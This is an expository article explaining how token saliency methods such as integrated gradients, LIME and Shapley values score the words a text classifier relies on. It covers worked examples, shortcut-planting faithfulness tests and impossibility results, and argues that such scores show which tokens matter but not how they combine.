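# Why token saliency shows which words a text classifier uses but not how it uses them

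## Text classifiers and the scores that saliency methods give to tokens

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, programs that label film reviews positive or negative, and programs that pick the most likely author of an unsigned essay. Many classifiers are now neural networks, whose sorting rules nobody writes down. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A person who inspects those numbers learns almost nothing about why a particular text got its label.

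A saliency method takes a trained classifier and a single text, and scores each word or piece of a word by its contribution to the output. Software then prints the text with the high-scoring words in colour. In *Interpreto*, a paper on a software library of such methods, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) show an example in which an emotion classifier labelled the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, and "thrilled" had the most colour. With some reservations, such scores can show which words an output depends on, but they do not show how the words interact or what the network computes between the text and the label.

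### From text to class score

Sentiment classification and author attribution draw on different kinds of words. A sentiment classifier labels a text positive or negative. The standard training material is film reviews, where much of the evidence is in words of open praise or complaint. Author attribution assigns a text to one of several candidate writers. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, counts it among the hardest problems in text classification. The best evidence for it is in words so plain that readers skip over them.

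In both tasks a neural classifier goes through the same stages. First, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the network takes as input. A token is a whole word or a piece of one. For example, one tokenizer splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). The network then looks up each token's embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers set during training. The text is now a grid of numbers with one row for each token.

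The grid passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail. For each position in the text, the attention block computes a weighted sum of information from other positions and adds the result to the row of numbers at that position. The weights depend on the rows. The feed-forward block then transforms each row separately and adds the result back in. After a few layers, the numbers at the position of "film" reflect the words around it as well as the word itself.

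At the end of the stack, the network multiplies a final list of numbers by a matrix to get one number for each class, called the class score or logit. Softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Saliency methods can work on either the class scores or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a review a score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", which makes the probability of "positive" 0.88. If a change to the text lowers the negative score to −1, the probability of "positive" rises to 0.95, even though the positive score, which is the network's evidence for that class, is still 2. Poché and colleagues made class scores the default in their library because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of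 all the classes.

### Token scores from gradients

Let $F$ be the class score, $x_i$ the embedding of the $i$-th token, and $x_{ij}$ the $j$-th number in that embedding. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score changes as $x_{ij}$ changes and all the other numbers stay fixed. The gradient of the class score with respect to token $i$ is the list of these derivatives, one for each number in the token's embedding. Standard software computes the gradients for every token of a text in one backward pass through the network.

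A list of several hundred derivatives is no use to someone who wants to colour in a word, so each method needs a way to boil the list down to a single number. The gradient norm takes its length:

$$a_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the token score that the method gives to token $i$. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds token scores for large language models on the same norm, and proves that the norm measures the largest change in the output that a small nudge of fixed length to the embedding could produce. The norm therefore measures sensitivity, but because it is never negative, it cannot separate tokens that raise the class score from tokens that lower it.

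Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the embedding number it belongs to and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The result can be positive or negative. It estimates how far the class score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays the same as at the actual text.

That assumption often fails. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example, a network with a single input number $x$ whose output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input both give the input a score of 0, even though the whole output is due to it. The Learning Interpretability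 Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial on film-review sentiment, notes that a user who sees a score of zero has no simple way to tell whether the token is irrelevant or the output is flat at that point.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to look at the slope along a whole route to the text, and not just at the text itself. Their method, integrated gradients, begins at a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. It averages the derivatives along the line and multiplies each average by the distance that the embedding number has travelled:

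$$a_i = \sum_j (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In the one-number example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the true value, though for a translation network they needed between 100 and 1,000.

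### Baseline and completeness

The score in the toy example equals the full change in the output because integrated gradients have a property called completeness. This means the token scores of a text add up to the text's class score minus the baseline's.

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. At every point on the straight line, the class score changes at a rate that is the sum of one contribution from each embedding number. Adding up this rate over the whole line gives the total change in the class score, and adding up the contributions from each token's embedding numbers gives that token's score.

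According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. A score of −1.2 is a share of −1.2 in a known total. Users can also check their scores against this total. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, the user has taken too few points along the line. Gradient times input does not guarantee completeness. On the flat stretch above, its scores add up to 0 even though the output has changed by 1.

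Integrated gradients requires a baseline input. For images, this is usually a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros because, in practice, unimportant words tend to have embeddings close to zero after training. They concede that no real text has such an embedding. The training data contains nothing like it, so the network's output for it is arbitrary. They also advise choosing a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, so that the token scores add up to approximately the output for the text and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline.

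Other baselines are real words. For a sentence about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, Miglani and colleagues replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "Dave" with "Sarah". The altered sentence is still natural English, but the scores now measure what "Palm Coast" contributes compared with "Seattle". A user who picked "Miami" would be making a different comparison.

The straight-line path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same part in the function and have the same values. Several later proofs single out integrated gradients using other assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these results strengthen the case for the method, but adds that none of them frees the scores from assumptions,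 because each fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

### Token scores from altered texts

A second family of methods runs the classifier on changed versions of the text and compares the outputs. These methods don't use derivatives, so they work even when the classifier's internals are inaccessible. The two families are closely related because, as Poché and colleagues remark, a gradient is the limit of such a comparison as the change becomes infinitely small.

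Occlusion, also known as feature ablation, is the simplest saliency method. It deletes each token in the text, one at a time, or replaces it with a baseline token, and leaves the others in place. The token's score is the resulting drop in the class score.

LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model that predicts this output from which words are present, and uses the model's weights as the word scores. In the Learning Interpretability Tool, LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation instead of using the network's own tokenizer, so its word scores often do not correspond one-to-one with the token scores of other methods.

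Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among the players of a cooperative game. With tokens as players, a token's Shapley value is its average effect on the class score when it joins each possible subset of the other tokens:

$$a_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ that leave out token $i$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $F(S)$ is the class score of the text with only the tokens in $S$ present. The fraction weights the subsets so that every order of adding the tokens counts equally. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the difference between the class scores of the text and the baseline. Computing them exactly takes a lot of computation because a sentence of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets. Software therefore estimates them by drawing random orders, adding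 the tokens one at a time and averaging the change in score from adding each token.

### A classifier that its token scores describe in full

A sentiment classifier with a three-word vocabulary is small enough to work through by hand. It gives "great" a weight of +2.0, "slow" a weight of −1.2 and "film" a weight of 0. Its class score for "positive" is the sum of the weights of the tokens in the text plus a constant of 0.1, called the bias. This makes it an additive model, because each token contributes a separate term to the score. "Great slow film" scores 0.1 + 2.0 − 1.2 + 0 = 0.9, and an empty text scores 0.1, the bias alone.

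The baseline here is the empty text. Occlusion gives "great" a score of 2.0, because removing it lowers the class score from 0.9 to −1.1. The Shapley value is also 2.0, because "great" adds exactly 2.0 to each of the four subsets of the other two words. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also give 2.0, because the slope is the same everywhere along the line from the baseline to the full text. All four methods give "slow" −1.2 and "film" 0. The three scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the class scores of the full text (0.9) and the baseline (0.1).

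The gradient norm is the exception. Suppose each word has an embedding of two numbers, say (1.5, 0.5) for "great", (−1.0, −0.2) for "slow" and (0.4, −0.4) for "film", and the classifier adds up all the numbers and the bias. Each word's numbers sum to the same weight as before. But every embedding number now has a derivative of 1, so the gradient for each token is (1, 1), with a length of about 1.41. "Film", which contributes nothing, gets the same score as "great". The gradient norm correctly shows that a nudge to any of the three embeddings would move the class score equally fast, but it does not measure how much each word contributes to that score.

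A token's score also depends on the choice of baseline. If the reference text is "slow slow film", the score for "great" becomes 3.2, the difference between +2.0 and −1.2, even though the classifier has not changed.

The scores, the bias and the instruction to add them fully describe this classifier, because all it does is look up the weights and add them. From these, a reader can work out that "slow film" gets −1.1 and "great film" gets 2.1. "Film slow great" gets 0.9 again, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

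The best-known use of a classifier like this one to study authorship is Mosteller and Wallace's (1963) work on the Federalist papers, *Inference in an Authorship Problem*. Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published these essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to 12 of the 77 that ran in newspapers. The two men wrote in a similar ornate style, and their sentences in the undisputed papers averaged 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

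Mosteller and Wallace compared how often Hamilton and Madison used particular words. They distrusted words like "war", whose frequency depends on the topic, and preferred filler words such as "by", "to" and "an". Their best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton would therefore contain about six uses on average, while one by Madison would probably contain none.

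One of their two analyses gives each paper a weighted sum,

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the rate of the $i$-th word in the paper and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights make $y$ large for Hamilton and small for Madison. Mosteller and Wallace picked and weighted the words on 23 Hamilton and 25 Madison papers, then tried the sum out on another 25 and 23 whose authors they also knew, and only then applied it to the disputed ones. In a paper of a given length, every further "upon" adds the same amount to $y$, wherever it stands and whatever surrounds it.

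Their main analysis used Bayes' theorem, but it has the same form. Nerbonne explains that Mosteller and Wallace treated words as if they occurred independently, which let them multiply the words' probabilities. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum with one term per word, and the odds assumed before any counting take the place of the bias. Words are not really independent, so Mosteller and Wallace measured how far the assumption failed and corrected for it. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 papers. A historian who doubts this conclusion can check the words, rates and weights to see exactly how they reached it.

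### Which tokens, how they combine, and by what steps

An explanation of a classifier's output can address at least three questions: which tokens matter, how their effects combine, and what internal steps lead from the tokens to the class score. For an additive model, a list of weights answers all three, provided the reader also knows that the model is additive. Saliency scores do not show this, although completeness can make it seem that they do. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are defined to add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for a baseline, and they do so for every classifier they apply to, however it combines its tokens. The sum would be just as exact for a network in which "slow" counted against a thriller and in favour of a love story.

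In a neural network, knowing which tokens affect the class score is not enough to know how the model uses them. Attention blocks mix information between positions, so a token's effect can depend on which other tokens are present or where they are. Researchers call this dependence interaction. The model also computes many intermediate quantities between the embeddings and the class score, and a list of token scores includes none of them. A model's mechanism is the set of internal steps and intermediate quantities by which it turns tokens into a class score.

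Even when a network only computes a sum, its token scores don't determine how it computes that sum. One network might add +2.0, −1.2 and 0 directly, while another totals the praise, totals the complaints, and subtracts the second total from the first. Both give every text the same class score, and integrated gradients assigns the same token scores in both. Sundararajan and colleagues require this of any acceptable method and call it implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* explains that without this requirement, the scores might carry information about a network's architecture. That information would contaminate the scores for someone who wants to know what contributed to an output, but it is part of what someone needs to learn how the network produced it.

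In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin was early to point out that an image saliency map shows which part of a picture a network uses, but not what the network does with that part. She gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so if the first explains why the picture might show a dog, the second ought to explain equally well why it might show a musical instrument.

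Rudin's husky example is weaker than the general claim it illustrates. Only some methods and some pictures give near-identical maps for two classes, and a method with signed scores can show more. In the three-word classifier, for example, the score of −1.2 for "slow" shows a direction and an amount as well as a place. But Rudin's claim would hold even if every class had a perfect map with every sign correct. Each map would still have only one number for each part of the picture and would not show what the network does with the parts together. Rudin's own conclusion goes much further. She wants people to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead build models they can read directly, such as the Federalist sum, an old example.

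Token scores don't show how a classifier uses words, and people who work on these scores do not dispute this limit. Sundararajan and colleagues end their paper by acknowledging that they have not addressed interactions between input features or the logic the network uses. Nine years later, Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between methods like theirs, which measure how the output responds to the input, and methods that trace computations through particular circuits inside a model, which require much greater resources.

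Token scores are still useful within those limits. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict the type of answer a question calls for, and integrated gradients showed that it relied on sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number. The method also identified "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no answer, in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley. The overall accuracy figure would not have revealed this rule, which no designer would have written.

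Identifying the tokens that matter is also difficult, because saliency methods can disagree. In one negative review from the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" positive scores for the negative label, while LIME gave both small negative scores.

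## What it means for a classifier to use a token, and how reliably scores reveal it

To judge between integrated gradients and LIME on "actress", a reader needs a way to find out, without relying on any saliency method, whether the classifier used the word. The simplest way is to change the word and run the classifier again. A model uses a token if changing it, within a stated set of alternatives, changes the class score. In symbols, a model with class score $F$ uses token $i$ of a text $x$ if

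$$F(x_{i \to r}) \neq F(x) \quad \text{for at least one } r \text{ in } R$$

Here $R$ is the set of alternatives, and $x_{i \to r}$ is the text with token $i$ replaced by $r$. An alternative can be another word, a blank, or nothing.

Whether the classifier uses a token depends on which alternatives are in $R$. Suppose the three-word sentiment classifier learns a fourth word, "superb", with the same weight of +2.0 as "great". Deleting "great" from "great slow film" lowers the class score from 0.9 to −1.1, but replacing it with "superb" leaves the score at 0.9. So the classifier uses "great" if deletion is among the alternatives, but not if "superb" is the only alternative. Both answers are correct because the score depends on whether the text contains a word of praise, but not on which of the two it is.

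For author attribution, a synonym is often the more informative replacement for a word. Replacing "upon" with "on" hardly changes a sentence's meaning, but it moves Mosteller and Wallace's sum towards Madison.

Even "remove the token" can mean several things in a neural network. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares several methods. One deletes the token, which moves every later token one place to the left, so the shift in position may cause part of any change in the output. Another leaves the token in place but stops the attention blocks from reading it, which keeps the other tokens in their positions. A third replaces the token with a special mask token.

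Removal also produces texts that nobody would write. Networks tend to give lower probabilities to inputs unlike their training data, so a drop in the output may come from the hole in the sentence and not from the loss of the word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposes filling the hole. A language model suggests words $r$ for the gap, each with a probability $q(r)$ based on the surrounding words, and the method averages the classifier's outputs over them:

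$$\bar{p}(y) = \sum_r q(r)\, p(y \mid x_{i \to r})$$

The token's score comes from comparing this average with the output for the original text. This avoids most of the odd sentences, but it doesn't measure the effect of deleting the token. If the surrounding words make the original word almost certain, the average will be close to the original output and the token will score near zero, even if deleting it would flip the label.

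A classifier may use tokens that a person would not pick. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it fits human intuition, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. A highlight on "actress" in a negative review looks like a mistake, but the classifier may have learned to associate the word with bad films. A highlight on "awful" looks right even if the classifier based its label on something else in the review. So nobody can tell whether a saliency method is faithful by judging whether its highlights make sense.

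### Planting the evidence

Checking a saliency method properly requires a classifier whose important tokens are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made such classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts, simple rules that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

They started with three English datasets. SST2 consists of short film-review texts of about 20 tokens, IMDB of film reviews about ten times as long, and the third of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. To each they added altered copies of real examples, which made the dataset 20% larger. An altered copy contained invented tokens at random positions, and these tokens alone decided its label. The rule took one of three forms:

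- **Single token.** One invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Tokens A and B both appear. If A comes first the label is 0, and if B comes first it is 1.

Bastings and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on the mixed data, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that processes tokens in sequence). To confirm that the networks had learned the rules, the researchers tested them on texts that each contained a planted shortcut. The networks got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while networks trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than chance. Nothing else in those texts could have predicted the labels, so a faithful method should rank the planted tokens first.

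The main measure was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted ones. The method could name one token for the single-token rule and two for the others. The SST2 results for the main methods were:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
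| Gradient, plain average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect for BERT. Its lowest precision across all three datasets was 0.87, on the long IMDB reviews. For the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two tokens in a pair. Gradient times input worked well for the LSTM but poorly for BERT, so a user can't rely on one method for every network. A method that worked on an easy rule could also fail on a harder one. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTMs, but its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35 when the rule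 needed a second token.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The first two rows of the table differ only in how they reduce the same derivatives to one number. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel in a plain average but not in the norm. Bastings and colleagues think this explains a much worse result from Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the average and found a planted token only 12% to 13% of the time.

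For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered most. With BERT on IMDB's single-token rule, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token that fills out short texts. With the mask token, precision fell to 0.80 when the method explained the probability instead of the class score. Using 1,000 points instead of 100 along the line from the baseline to the input made little difference. LIME did better with 1,000 altered texts than with 100, and usually did better when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, appeared in the data used to train BERT on the task.

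A developer who doesn't know the answer in advance has no such table. Bastings and colleagues give an example from an ordinary BERT sentiment classifier, in which the gradient norm ranked the token "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. The methods may disagree partly because they measure different things. The norm has no sign, so a token that counts strongly against the label can rank highest under the norm and lowest under a signed method. That can't explain the middle ranking from integrated gradients, though, and a developer who wanted to know whether the classifier had learned something about Clint Eastwood still couldn't tell from these rankings.

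Under the ordered-pair rule, the label depends on the order of two planted tokens, A and B, and neither predicts anything by itself. For BERT on SST2, the gradient norm marked both tokens every time, the best possible result for a saliency method on this test. But it marked both whichever came first, so the highlights don't show that order matters. Someone looking at them would learn that A and B matter, and could easily but wrongly conclude that each is evidence for the label.

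### Tests on newer models

The planted tokens in these experiments were unusually easy to find because they almost always determined the label and never appeared in normal English. BERT and the LSTM are also small and old by current standards. Two more recent tests use weaker evidence for the label or larger models, and their results are less encouraging.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted real actors' names in IMDB reviews, with one actor appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews. To check that the model used the names, they changed only the names in the test reviews. Swapping in the actor from the negative reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84%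 to 54%, and swapping in the actor from the positive reviews cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

They then compared the scores each method gave the bad actor's name with those it gave random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did, as did their own new method, which takes its scores from particular attention heads. The comparison used absolute values, so it tested only whether a method detected the name, not whether it gave its score the right sign.

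Most texts have no planted answer. For these, researchers usually measure comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes when they remove the high-scoring tokens, and sufficiency, which is how well the original output is preserved when they keep only those tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a popular version of these measures. That version randomly keeps or blanks each token, with a probability set by the token's score, so a method that assigns higher scores keeps more of the text. On IMDB with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients, and got the better sufficiency result.

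Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling every method's scores so that each method kept the same share of the text on average. They tested Llama and Mistral models of seven to eight billion parameters and found that no method was consistently best. On SST2, random scores beat all four standard gradient methods on comprehensiveness in both models (0.312 against 0.290 to 0.306 in one, and 0.466 against 0.374 to 0.435 in the other), but all four gradient methods beat random scores on sufficiency. Methods that outperformed random scores generally did so only when the test kept or removed about half of the text or more.

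These are poor results for the gradient methods, but their scores do contain some information, since random scores do clearly worse on sufficiency. The test also blanks a token by setting its embedding to zero, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting inputs may differ from real text. A method could therefore be right about which words matter in real sentences and still score poorly on this test.

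Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested how useful token scores are by feeding scores from large translation models into the attention blocks of a smaller model and checking whether its translations improved. Scores based on attention helped most, while integrated gradients and most other gradient methods gave smaller and less consistent gains. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because scores that already resemble attention weights are probably easier for an attention block to use.

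Scores seem to detect an effect more reliably than they identify its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores with the effects of direct interventions on 116 features inside a model. Scores from SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and from integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. Their correlation with the direction was not statistically significant, and in the linear case it was −0.05. These features were not tokens, so the numbers don't transfer directly to highlighted text, but they are a reason to check a score's sign before relying on it.

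### Saliency maps of randomised networks

Some critics doubt that saliency maps depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and drew a new saliency map at each stage. If a map shows what the network learned, randomizing the weights should change it drastically.

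Maps from the plain gradient changed when the weights were randomised, but maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that throws away negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The Guided Backprop maps still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. A simple edge detector, which has no training and no access to the network, produced similar pictures.

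Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a person could still make out a bird in the maps from both methods. But the randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores, and the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the bird's visibility to the multiplication in both formulas, which lets the shape of the input show through whatever the derivatives are.

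This is a serious warning about judging maps by eye, but it applies only partly to text. Guided Backprop is not among the methods that Bastings and colleagues or Huang and Chan tested on language, and highlighted text has no outline for a reader to recognise. But the scores still involve multiplying by the embedding, so a token whose embedding contains large numbers tends to get a large score, positive or negative, even from a network that has learned nothing.

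*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the images and the task. When the task involved several objects and only one of them decided the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed. Passing also proves little. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. A program that scrambled a network's weights into meaningless numbers and printed them as token scores would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

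### A proof that some scores can be no better than guessing

The experiments leave open the possibility that a better baseline or a more careful calculation would make the scores reliable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for one kind of question no such improvement can help. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

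- **Complete.** The definition is the same as for integrated gradients, except that the baseline can be a whole set of inputs, with the average output over the set in place of a single output.
- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score it would get from its own term alone.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. In text, the features would be tokens or their embedding numbers.

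Bilodeau and colleagues ask how a model behaves when one feature changes a little and the others stay fixed, and they treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same whenever feature $j$ moves by less than some distance $\delta$, and the alternative that it changes by at least $\varepsilon$. The user sees only the scores and uses a rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects it. Both are worst-case figures over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

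The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the small region that the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that region with a range of simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Then for every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

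A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule based on complete and linear scores can do better.

The idea behind the proof is visible in a model with one input number. Take a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 2. Completeness forces the score to equal $F(2) - F(0)$, whatever happens in between. Here are three possible models:

- The first is Sundararajan and colleagues' function, which rises to 1 and then stays flat. Its score is 1, and small changes around 2 have no effect.
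- The second is a straight line, $F(x) = x/2$. Its score is also 1, but small changes around 2 do have an effect.
- The third falls from 0 to −1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then climbs with a slope of 1, passing through 0 at an input of 2. Its score is 0, although it is the steepest of the three at that point.

An input can therefore score 1 both in a model that is sensitive at 2 and in one that isn't, and a score of 0 doesn't show that the input is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such pairs of models for any local behaviour and any score, by adjusting the model far from the input until the score reaches the required value.

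The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that misleading models exist, not that training usually produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limit with a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear score disagrees in sign with the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

They also ran experiments on trained networks, using five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the experiments used text.

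The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and doesn't depend on a baseline. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the correct answer to the sensitivity question, since a derivative is by definition the effect of a very small change. This is less useful for language than for credit scores. A bank can ask what would happen if an applicant earned slightly more, but replacing "great" with any other word is a larger change, and the gradient isn't guaranteed to predict its effect.

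The theorem can apply to text even though words are discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values, with more complicated notation. In the four-word sentiment classifier with an empty baseline, "great" gets a score of 2.0 in "great slow film", and it would get the same score if the weight of "superb" were 0 or −5. The score compares "great" with no word, so it can't show what would happen if "superb" replaced "great".

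Integrated gradients and Shapley values do better on the comparison they were built for, which is between a text and a baseline. Both satisfy completeness, meaning that the token scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the text and its output on the baseline. If the text has a single token, its score therefore exactly equals the effect of replacing it with the baseline. In a longer text, completeness guarantees only the total, so one token's score can differ from the effect of changing that token alone.

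### Querying the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To learn whether the output is sensitive to a feature, a user can try $n$ random values of that feature near the original and see whether the output moves. If the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, this test never reports an effect that isn't there, and its sensitivity is

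$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The fraction is the worst-case chance that a single query detects a real effect. For an output change of 0.01, a feature range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4, so five queries detect an effect at least 92% of the time. Testing combinations of features takes far more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features at once with the same settings would take about 20,000.

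Testing a single token directly takes little compute. The user lists alternatives, puts each one in the token's place and runs the classifier, which is how Eshuijs and colleagues established that GPT-2 used their actors' names. Token scores still help the user choose which tokens to test first, because a long review has hundreds of them. A developer with the "eastwood" review could replace the name with those of 50 other directors and compare the 51 class scores. If any differ, the classifier uses the name. If all 51 are the same, those 50 replacements have no effect, but deleting the name might still change the result.

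## Interaction: why one score per token cannot show how tokens combine

A developer can find out which words a classifier uses by swapping each word of a review in turn and rerunning the classifier. But the developer still can't predict the output for a new review that shares half of those words, because the output also depends on how the words combine, which one number per word can't show.

### Departures from additivity

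In an additive model, a token contributes the same amount to the class score in every text. Interaction is any departure from this. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives "not good" as a simple example. Interacting words don't have to be next to each other. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "even" and "sorrow" in the positive sentence "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness".

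For two tokens, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. The class score $F$ is additive if it equals one function of $x_1$ plus another function of $x_2$. If no such pair of functions exists, the tokens interact. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, show that four class scores are enough to check:

$$\delta = [F(1,1) - F(0,1)] - [F(1,0) - F(0,0)]$$

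The left bracket is the effect of adding token 1 when token 2 is present, and the right bracket is the effect when token 2 is absent. The tokens interact exactly when $\delta$ is not zero. A larger set of tokens interacts if $F$ can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one token of the set.

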